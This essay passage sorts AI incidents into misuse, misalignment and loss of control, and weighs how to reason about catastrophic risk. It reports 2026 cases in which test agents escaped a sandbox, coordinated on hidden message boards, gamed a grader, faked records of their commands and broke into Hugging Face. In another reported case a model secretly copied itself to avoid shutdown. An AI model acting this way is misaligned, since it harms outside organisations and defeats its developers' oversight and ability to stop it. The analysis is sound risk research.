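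The sabotage result bears more directly on branch C. If a developer uses AI systems to write its monitoring tools, a model that quietly weakens those tools could make oversight fail even if research got no faster. Anthropic observed the sabotage attempts in a test where researchers were looking for them. In ordinary work, the danger would depend on how often such a model reached internal use and whether anyone carefully checked the code it wrote.

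## Incidents that fit more than one category

On 16 July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its live infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an attacker using AI agents, and left open whether the attacker had jailbroken a commercial model or used an open one. That would have been misuse, branch A of the example argument. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, that they had been taking a test, and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. This disclosure moved the same intrusion to branch B.

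"AI cyberattack" describes both versions equally well, so the label is little use for sorting such cases. Five questions do better:

- Did a person intend harm?
- Did the instructions cover the act?
- Had somebody deliberately removed safeguards?
- Could the operators stop it, and how soon?
- What damage followed?

Intent distinguishes misuse from the other categories. The model's instructions and the missing safeguards affect how much an incident reveals about the model's own tendencies. Whether the operators could stop the system helps determine whether the incident involved loss of control, and the amount of damage helps determine how severe it was.

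### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without direct internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents behind the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

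The behaviour began in training, two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent was given a spreadsheet task on 8 May, but the files for it were on the internet, which the agent couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to get out through the service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. Four days later, another agent left a note in the same service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used what they learned from these notes to reach the internet.

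OpenAI had several chances to step in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

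By the end of 8 July, the agents had internet access and a message board again. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and the research organisation Redwood Research, covers the next few days. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. On 11 July, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents joined the attack before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to Sol.

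OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. Some were impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited. The agents soon worked out how to generate the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they got each answer, so they broke into another company to get past that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the agents' scores didn't improve.

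Accounts of the agents' motive differ slightly, but both describe an attempt to cheat on a test. Hugging Face believes that the agents were trying to steal test solutions (reconstruction quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, conclude that most were trying to learn how the grader worked.

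Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then weighed that against its goal. A second had doubts and paused, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" on the board. A few refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents as active on the board in this period, and over 90% of them joined in.

OpenAI was late to link the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The agents were still active, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An alert that day started the investigation that linked the two cases on 20 July. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the known workloads of the research model's family by 23 July,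 then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. They opened no customer content except five datasets that appeared to relate to the benchmark. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the breach to law enforcement. The agents had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services.

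Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards stopped them from processing the attackers' commands, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Safeguards meant to prevent misuse therefore hindered a defender, even though the incident involved no misuse.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected runs across the three incidents. PBS names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

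These models reached the internet without breaking out, because an outside partner's test environment was connected to it by mistake. They were looking for a hidden piece of text, as in any hacking challenge. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* explains that Claude came across real systems and took them for part of the exercise. This closely resembles the case in the first section, where an agent attacked a live machine because its outdated settings gave it the wrong address. The breaches therefore count as mistakes in Google DeepMind's scheme, whereas the Hugging Face attack looks more like misalignment because many agents knew they were acting outside their task.

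The distinction is somewhat unclear because the breaches may also reveal a tendency to carry on when the evidence is ambiguous. A careful human tester who found an unfamiliar company's systems in the exercise might have stopped to ask.

The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found the three incidents by 24 July. It told the organisations on 27 July. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three had not noticed the intrusion, while ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reports that none had. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident.

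The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. Its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classes the case as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. That describes the environments fairly but fits the models less well, since they did roughly what the exercise required on the wrong machines.

### The five answers compared

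Two cases from earlier sections make useful comparisons: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and AISI's 122 test runs of July 2026.

| Case | Intent to harm | Instructions covered the act | Safeguards deliberately removed | Operators could stop it | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Yes, the attackers' | Yes | No, the attackers deceived the model | Yes, and the attackers approved each important step | Data stolen from a handful of organisations |
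| Hugging Face | No | No, only attacks on the test software | Yes, for the test | Yes, but OpenAI acted only from 19 July, eight days after agents first ran code there | Private code, credentials and benchmark data taken |
| Anthropic's three breaches | No | No, though the models took the targets for part of the test | Yes, for the tests | Not at the time; Anthropic found the earliest about three months later | Unauthorised access to three organisations' live systems |
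| AISI's runs | No | Unclear, and some prompts were faulty | Yes, for the test | Yes, within an hour of the alert, three days after the activity began | None found |

GTG-1002 is the only case of misuse and the only one in which the people in charge knew what the system was doing as it happened. In the three test cases, the delay came from failing to notice. Staff at OpenAI and AISI could end the runs once they looked, so neither case meets the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. All three test cases would be deviations on Apollo Research's scale, since nothing in the published accounts suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion.

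To stop OpenAI's agents, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and one version of the research model was still running more than a week after the discovery. An operator who must find all of a system's footholds before stopping it has weaker control than one who can simply end a run.

The safeguards column also needs careful reading. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. Like AISI's results on Astra, the breach is therefore stronger evidence about models inside laboratories than about the versions customers use.

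Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. AISI's disclosure followed within days, and the next day Meta announced that one of its models had hacked another company after Meta accidentally gave the model internet access. Several developers have now had the same kind of accident, but the four disclosures aren't enough to tell how common this behaviour is in ordinary work, because at least three of them come from tests in which models were given hacking tasks.

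### Four readings of the Hugging Face breach

Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, called the breach a "warning shot" in an Associated Press story carried by WTOP. He concluded that developers should not make the models smarter, which would probably require global cooperation. His reading fits the facts that surprised people most: agents found unknown flaws in a live company's systems, hundreds of agents coordinated without permission, and most continued after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

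OpenAI also calls the breach a warning shot, but draws a milder conclusion. It wants better safeguards, and slower development where the safeguards can't keep up. Those who call the breach a warning shot therefore disagree about whether developers can make more capable models safe enough.

Vishal Misra offers a less alarming reading, that the agents did what OpenAI trained them to do. Gulf News also quotes him as saying that they communicated because training had rewarded communication. OpenAI's findings partly support him. The company had trained the research model to persist and collaborate. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed hidden files and system settings to cheat, and training then reinforced this. OpenAI also believes that the secret message boards grew out of training that allowed agents to work together.

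The agents were "trained to do" this in the sense that OpenAI's training produced the behaviour, but OpenAI didn't want it. That is close to the ordinary definition of misalignment, so Misra's account of the cause is compatible with Soares' alarm about the result. Misra's view also fits the account of the victim, Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who worked on its technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nothing in the investigations suggests that the agents sought power or freedom for its own sake.

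Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, has accused the company of negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists OpenAI's failure to act on earlier signs as a main finding of the company's own report. The escape is weak support for the accusation, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents used flaws that nobody knew about. The missed alerts are much stronger support. OpenAI already monitored agents' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is slightly optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with hindsight from this incident.

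Negligence explains why the agents got so far and why nobody stopped them for so long, but not why they attempted the attack. If the sandbox had held, Hugging Face would have been safe, but OpenAI would still have had a model that attacks other companies to pass a test.

Schneier asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also escaped. One of his readers replied that prosecutors could prove intent in the Morris case, whereas this breach looks more like recklessness. Schneier also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

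John Thickstun of Cornell University doubts how OpenAI presents the incident. He points out that the company needs to raise money, and that investors take claims that a model is dangerous as evidence that it is powerful. This may well explain why OpenAI was so ready to call the incident "unprecedented". But it isn't a reason to doubt that the incident happened, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion before anyone had connected it to OpenAI, and reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions largely from logs it recovered itself.

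His suspicion matters more for claims that only OpenAI can check, such as the hundredfold drop. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and the earlier behaviour in training. The evidence for negligence therefore comes mostly from OpenAI's own account, which is at least an admission against its interest.

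The four readings mostly answer different questions. Misra explains where the behaviour came from, Guerrero-Saade why it reached a real victim, and Thickstun why the company described it as it did, while Soares considers what might happen next. All four could be right about their own question, but they imply different remedies. Better sandboxes and monitoring would largely solve the problem if its main cause is poor security. If the main cause is what training teaches the models, better sandboxes would only delay further incidents, and a more capable model may find another flaw in them.

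### How the EU Code and California's law sort the breach

Companies that have to report an incident must decide how to categorise it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must report serious incidents involving its most advanced models to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also wants developers to record relevant information before an incident happens, because that information is easily lost afterwards.

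The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a heading that includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" and cyberattacks. The same heading and deadline therefore cover a thief stealing a model's weights, which is an ordinary crime, and a model copying its own weights to an outside server, which would be an early step towards a system that nobody can switch off.

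The Hugging Face breach fits the heading as a cyberattack. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents copied their own weights out of OpenAI. If the breach counts as serious, which seems likely given the administrator access, the five-day period would start on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were involved. It is harder to say which model counts. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model. Sol was already on sale and its agents took part in the attack, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the rules didn't apply.

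GTG-1002 would go under the same heading, even though people directed it. This is sensible for an emergency deadline, because the victim needs help quickly whatever the cause. But a count of such reports would not be a valid measure of either misuse or loss of control. The Code also requires an analysis of the causes, which would distinguish the two.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, uses both conduct and harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

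- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The Hugging Face agents' conduct fits both of the last two descriptions. They carried out a cyberattack without supervision, and they got around OpenAI's controls on them. Neither company has reported any injuries or losses near $1 billion, so the breach was not a catastrophe under the statute. It could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the definition covers what is foreseeable as well as what has happened.

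OpenAI had to report the breach only if it was a "critical safety incident", which is a separate term. Three of the term's four forms require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, so they don't apply. The remaining form covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

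This form might apply, because in at least 96 transcripts agents had faked part of the record of their own actions, showing a harmless command in place of the one they had run. ExploitGym tests hacking and isn't designed to provoke this behaviour. However, Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials of the technique, and in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader rather than people. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that a grader is neither a control nor a monitor, but a regulator could answer that a technique for falsifying records works on any monitor that relies on them.

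California's SB 53 separates GTG-1002 from the Hugging Face breach, while the EU Code groups them together. People approved the important steps of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so it arguably had meaningful human oversight, even though those people were the attackers. On a plain reading, the cyberattack wording in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude an attack in which a gang used a model to cause $2 billion of damage while supervising it closely, but would include the same attack by an unsupervised agent. The definition therefore covers the cyber side of branch B but leaves out much of branch A.

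## How mixing the categories distorts risk assessment

Mixing up code generation, cyber offence and loss of control can make a danger look larger or smaller than it is, and can lead people to guard against the wrong danger. Five errors of this kind appear in news articles, policy reports and political argument, sometimes alongside careful distinctions.

### Using evidence about one danger for another

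In September 2026, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown, news outlets tried to explain the danger to general readers. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* describes three ways AI could harm people: someone could deliberately use it to do harm, a system could cause harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, or a system could develop an aim that conflicts with people's aims.

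This division roughly matches the difference between misuse and misalignment, but the article applies it inconsistently. As an example of a system with a conflicting aim, it quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on one that resists being switched off so that it can achieve "the given goal", which is a goal that people gave it.

The article also traces "the current AI panic" to the Hugging Face breach and to a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a fair account of why people were alarmed, but a reader could easily take the breach, which hurt nobody, as evidence for the warning.

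ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), an ABC News explainer, makes this slide more directly. It describes AI that keeps getting better at training itself until humans can no longer control it, which is branch C of the example argument, then reports that this concern "drew added urgency from some analysts" after the Hugging Face breach. The breach provides little evidence that AI can rapidly improve itself, and Peter Slattery, an MIT researcher quoted in the article, says the feasibility of such self-improvement is very uncertain. But the breach is relevant to one part of branch C, because it involved a failure of oversight.

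### Counting one ability several times

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, divides AI risks into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, gradual effects on society, and catastrophic or existential risks. Hacking ability raises concern in three of them. The report lists cyberattacks under misuse, cites tests of hacking skill as a reason to worry about both misuse and critical systems, and mentions cyberattacks again in discussing catastrophic risks.

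Each mention of the tests is reasonable, but the three mentions are not independent findings. If the tests overstate what models can do against well-defended networks, the case for concern weakens in all three areas.

Incident statistics can lead to the same error. The OECD's monitor of media reports can give one incident several harm labels, and the conference's chart shows each type of harm as a share of all labels. If 100 incidents have one label each and another 50 have three each, those 50 make up a third of the incidents but 60% of the labels.

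The conference explains this method and warns against reading too much into the number of records. That number rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025, and passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. Media coverage and collection methods affect the count, so AI incidents may not have grown at that rate.

### Choosing a safeguard for the wrong cause

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the AI developer's first open model. The main safety result in the abstract is that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is relevant to the risk of an extortion gang asking for an exploit, but it doesn't show what Beam does when nobody asks for anything harmful.

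Reflection tested this separately. Another AI model simulated a working environment, gave Beam an ordinary task, and left it an opportunity to weaken people's control over it. In the scenarios about unauthorised persistence, such as continuing to run after an authorised stop, Beam attempted or carried out a clear violation in about 30% of the valid runs.

All of these violations came from one scenario. Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish a job, so it began copying itself to an outside workspace where the copy could finish the work. It never told anyone, and in its reasoning it typically acknowledged beforehand that the copying was not allowed. Since this was one of three persistence scenarios, Beam probably did this in most runs of that scenario.

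Better refusal training might not help here, because there was no harmful request to refuse. Blocking transfers to outside machines would help regardless of why the model attempted them. Reflection already relies on similar external limits in a live trial where Beam runs a vending business in the company's New York office. Reflection's partner, Andon Labs, caps Beam's spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers.

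A safeguard against loss of control can also fail to stop criminals from misusing a model. The Straits Times describes a US bill that would require developers of advanced models to maintain the technical ability to turn them off. That ability could stop an agent on the developer's own machines, but not a gang running a downloaded open model on its own hardware.

### Leaving an incident with nobody responsible

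When an incident crosses categories, each team that sees part of it may assume another team is responsible. For example, an agent that cheats on a test by breaking through a network concerns both the people who run the test and those who guard the network. Before the Hugging Face breach, warnings reached several people at OpenAI, but no one stopped the agents for good. The published accounts don't show that confusion over categories was the cause.

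Governments have a similar gap. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Near misses are especially likely to go unreported because there is no victim to complain. Fewer than 30% also had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed some arrangements.

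The conference proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party controls, such as the model, its permissions or the application. This avoids much of the argument over labels. For example, Replit controlled what its agent could reach, whether or not the deletion of the database counts as a loss of control. After the deletion, the company separated customers' development databases from their live ones.

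### Rejecting one risk because of another

People also judge several risks by the most or least convincing of them. On 14 September, President Donald Trump rejected new guardrails for AI and blamed growing concern about advanced models partly on a "SICK conspiracy". According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, he has also called warnings about AI a "hoax". He has other reasons for opposing a slowdown, above all competition with China. But "hoax" covers warnings about both hackers and extinction, and completely refuting the extinction scenario would not change the danger from hackers.

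Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, judges the risk of losing control of AI separately from the risk of misuse. He told ABC News that he hadn't yet seen a compelling argument for how an existential catastrophe could happen, and that shortages of computing power and good data limit how far models can improve. Yet he sees a "real risk" that AI will let malicious people do harm on an unprecedented scale, for instance with a biological weapon. New evidence could change either judgement without affecting the other.

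The reverse error is to dismiss a later catastrophe because AI is causing harm today. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* objects that some critics simply push existential risk aside in this way. Today's harms may deserve more money or attention, but they aren't evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

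Loose labels make this kind of dismissal more tempting. Stix and colleagues worry that people will stop taking loss of control seriously if the term covers minor mishaps. They warn that the lack of a workable definition invites such false alarms, which they call "crying wolf", and could also make real early warning signs harder to recognise. They consider this danger plausible but haven't tested it.

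The World Internet Conference provides a mild example of the labelling problem. It discusses the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's breaches under catastrophic and existential risks, where it says that "actual harms are emerging". A reader who notices that the damage was far from catastrophic might wrongly conclude that the whole category is exaggerated.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

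The *Nature* editorial reflects a common claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States, though the second included 1,500 participants from the United Kingdom.

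Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated outcomes, including immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

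The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. In the first experiment, belief that AI could cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. If the headlines had distracted people from those harms, concern about them should have fallen.

The second experiment came closest to showing distraction. Participants who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction (adjusted p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent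 evidence of distraction.

The experiments provide good evidence about the effect of reading a few headlines once, but not about the effect of years of coverage. They also don't show whether fear of runaway AI affects concern about cyberattacks, because they compared existential risk with a broad set of social harms.

Institutions might also respond differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle whether talk of extinction changes funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate harms has held steady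 or grown. This trend weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since attention might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

Extinction warnings can also fail to move people even when they don't distract them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the message is about closer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health.

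### Polls that ask about the risks separately

Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that Americans distinguish between these risks when asked about each one separately. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Majorities in every party saw a high risk of hacking, but 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The poll also found that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, which is close to passive loss of control.

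The hacking question still combines two branches of the example argument, because it doesn't specify whether a person directs the AI. The survey in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) makes that distinction. Most of its 2,051 respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use models to harm others.

Other polls are harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent "serious harm to society". The respondents might have been thinking of lost jobs, hackers or extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control,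 and about as many say the same about protecting workers. That question measures priorities, so someone could consider human control highly important and still think losing it is unlikely.

Headlines can also blur answers that a poll kept separate. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that more than half of Americans in a Politico survey believed AI could wipe out humanity. That total includes 26% who called the risk "moderate", 20% who called it significant and 17% who thought the outcome almost certain. The last two groups add up to 37%, close to the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in the other poll. These figures describe people's fears, which can be mistaken about both hacking and extinction.

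### Separate ratings in practice

Reflection's safety framework rates loss of control and cyber offence separately and by different criteria.

| | Loss of control | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| What Reflection asks | Can people still monitor the model, test it reliably and intervene? | Does the model shift the balance between attackers and defenders? |
| Main tests | 16 simulated scenarios with 20 runs each, plus tests of how easily a monitor can spot unwanted behaviour | 50 hacking challenges from the security company Irregular |
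| Beam's results | No violations on resisting shutdown or weakening oversight, about 10% on tampering with evaluations, about 30% on unauthorised persistence | Solved 9 of 14 easy challenges, about half of 21 medium ones, some of 14 hard ones, and not the single expert one |
| What the tests can't show | Whether Beam could succeed against real controls | Whether Beam could break into hardened, defended systems |
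| Rating | Limited | Limited |

Reflection AI states that the scenarios measure propensity rather than capability, and that the hacking challenges are only a proxy for real attacks. It didn't use Beam's modest hacking results to argue that the model is easy to control, or Beam's high refusal rate to argue that the model can't hack.

The ratings should be interpreted with caution. "Limited" means that Beam does not add materially to the risk from comparable open models. If all open models became much better at hacking, a far more dangerous successor could receive the same rating. Reflection also calls Beam's violation rates low and attributes the violations to a focus on finishing tasks rather than self-preservation. But 30% is hard to call low, and an unauthorised copy is equally hard to remove in either case.

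The World Internet Conference grades the strength of the evidence separately from the severity of the harm. For misuse and crime, it finds strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, and says they have already caused substantial harm. For catastrophic risks, it finds that the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement, while the potential consequences are severe. Separate grades make it harder to dismiss a severe risk because the evidence is thin, or to treat a risk as proven because its consequences would be severe.

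Under the conference's scheme, frequent but local harms call for quick containment, while harms that could be widespread and irreversible call for testing before release and a way to shut the system down. The scheme has no numerical thresholds, so two governments could use it and set different priorities.

### What separate ratings can miss

The conference stresses that its five risk areas are not independent and that a single incident often involves several. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology gave ABC11 an example of how they might combine, in which vague instructions prompt a swarm of agents to attack hospitals. This would require agents that can hack and tend to go beyond their task, and operators who fail to stop them in time. An assessor who considered each of these factors separately might not find any of them alarming.

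Beam's tests don't show whether it would break into a real system on its own initiative to finish copying itself. The hacking challenges measure what Beam can do when told to break in, and the simulated scenarios show what it attempts without that instruction.

A model can also score low on propensity because it lacks ability. Several of the models that Reflection compared with Beam scored zero in the copying scenario because they didn't detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A successor with the same tendencies that did detect this might start copying itself, so a developer can't assume that the earlier score still holds once the model's abilities improve.

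Evaluators can test some combinations directly, as AISI did when it counted GPT-6 Astra's completed supply-chain attacks in a simulation. Such a test is closer to the event people fear, but evaluators still need to measure skill and propensity separately.

Some links between categories work more slowly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI systems could make other threats to humanity worse, even if nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence. If so, the choice between addressing present harms and preventing future catastrophe is partly a false one. The paper describes possible mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work.

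These are strong objections to a developer that declares a model safe because it passed several separate tests. They give much less support to someone who predicts catastrophe from a coding score alone, because anyone who claims that dangers combine still needs evidence that each one is present and that one would lead to the next.

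## How to test an argument one step at a time

Estimating how likely a catastrophe is requires judging how one danger would lead to the next, as well as rating each danger separately. One way to do this is to split the argument into premises, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply the probabilities.

The answer will still be a judgement. People in the AI industry often share their "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific way to determine such odds. Going step by step is useful mainly because it helps two people who disagree find the premise they disagree about.

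### The procedure

1. State the conclusion with a date and a severity.
2. Write each premise so that it could turn out to be false.
3. Estimate the probability of each premise, assuming that the earlier ones are true.
4. Name the evidence that would raise or lower each estimate.
5. Look for other routes to the same outcome.

The claim "AI will cause a catastrophe" has no date, so it can never be proved false, and no threshold of severity, so its supporters could count any bad outage as confirmation. A better version for branch A would be "By the end of 2030, people use AI systems in a cyberattack that kills at least 1,000 people." Someone who thinks that 100 deaths would be a catastrophe can lower the number, but the result is a different claim with a probability at least as high.

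"AI can hack" is a poor premise because it is already true of any model that can break into a practice server. A premise that could turn out to be false is that, by the end of 2028, criminals will have access to a model that can take over a hospital network in at least one attempt in ten while security staff are defending it. Evaluators could build such a network and find that every available model fails.

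The probability of a premise can depend on the premises before it. After an ordinary attack, a hospital can probably call in outside specialists and recover within days. But if the earlier premises include an attack on hundreds of hospitals at once, those specialists are busy elsewhere, so a slow recovery is much more likely.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the premise were true than if it were false. If someone gives the hospital premise a probability of 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. A test result that is three times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A result that is equally likely either way leaves the odds at 1 to 4.

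This is why success on an undefended cyber range is weak evidence for the hospital premise. A model that can get past security staff would almost certainly succeed there, but a model that can't might succeed too. Failure on the same range would be strong evidence against the premise, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one.

Finally, an argument can fail even though its conclusion is true. The extortion gang might get into the hospital by bribing an employee, and refuting step 2 of the example argument does not refute branch C.

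### The chain rule

The mathematical basis for the procedure is the chain rule of probability:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The rule is always correct, but people often leave out the "given" and multiply probabilities they estimated separately.

Suppose half of all hospitals run their computers carefully and half carelessly. At a careless hospital, there is a 90% chance that attackers get in and a 90% chance that the backups fail. At a careful one, each chance is 10%. Across all hospitals, each failure has a probability of 50%. But a hospital where attackers have got in is probably a careless one, so the chance that its backups fail is 82%. The probability of both failures is therefore 50% × 82%, or 41%, rather than the 25% you would get by multiplying the two overall probabilities.

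Small differences in the estimates can also change the combined probability a lot. Five steps at 0.9 each give 0.59, while five at 0.7 give 0.17. Two people who disagree mildly about every step can therefore disagree about whether the outcome is likely.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is a well-known example of this method. Its argument resembles branch B, but hacking is only one of many ways a system might gain power. The conclusion specifies a date, 2070, and a severity, existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe here is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

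The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
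| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
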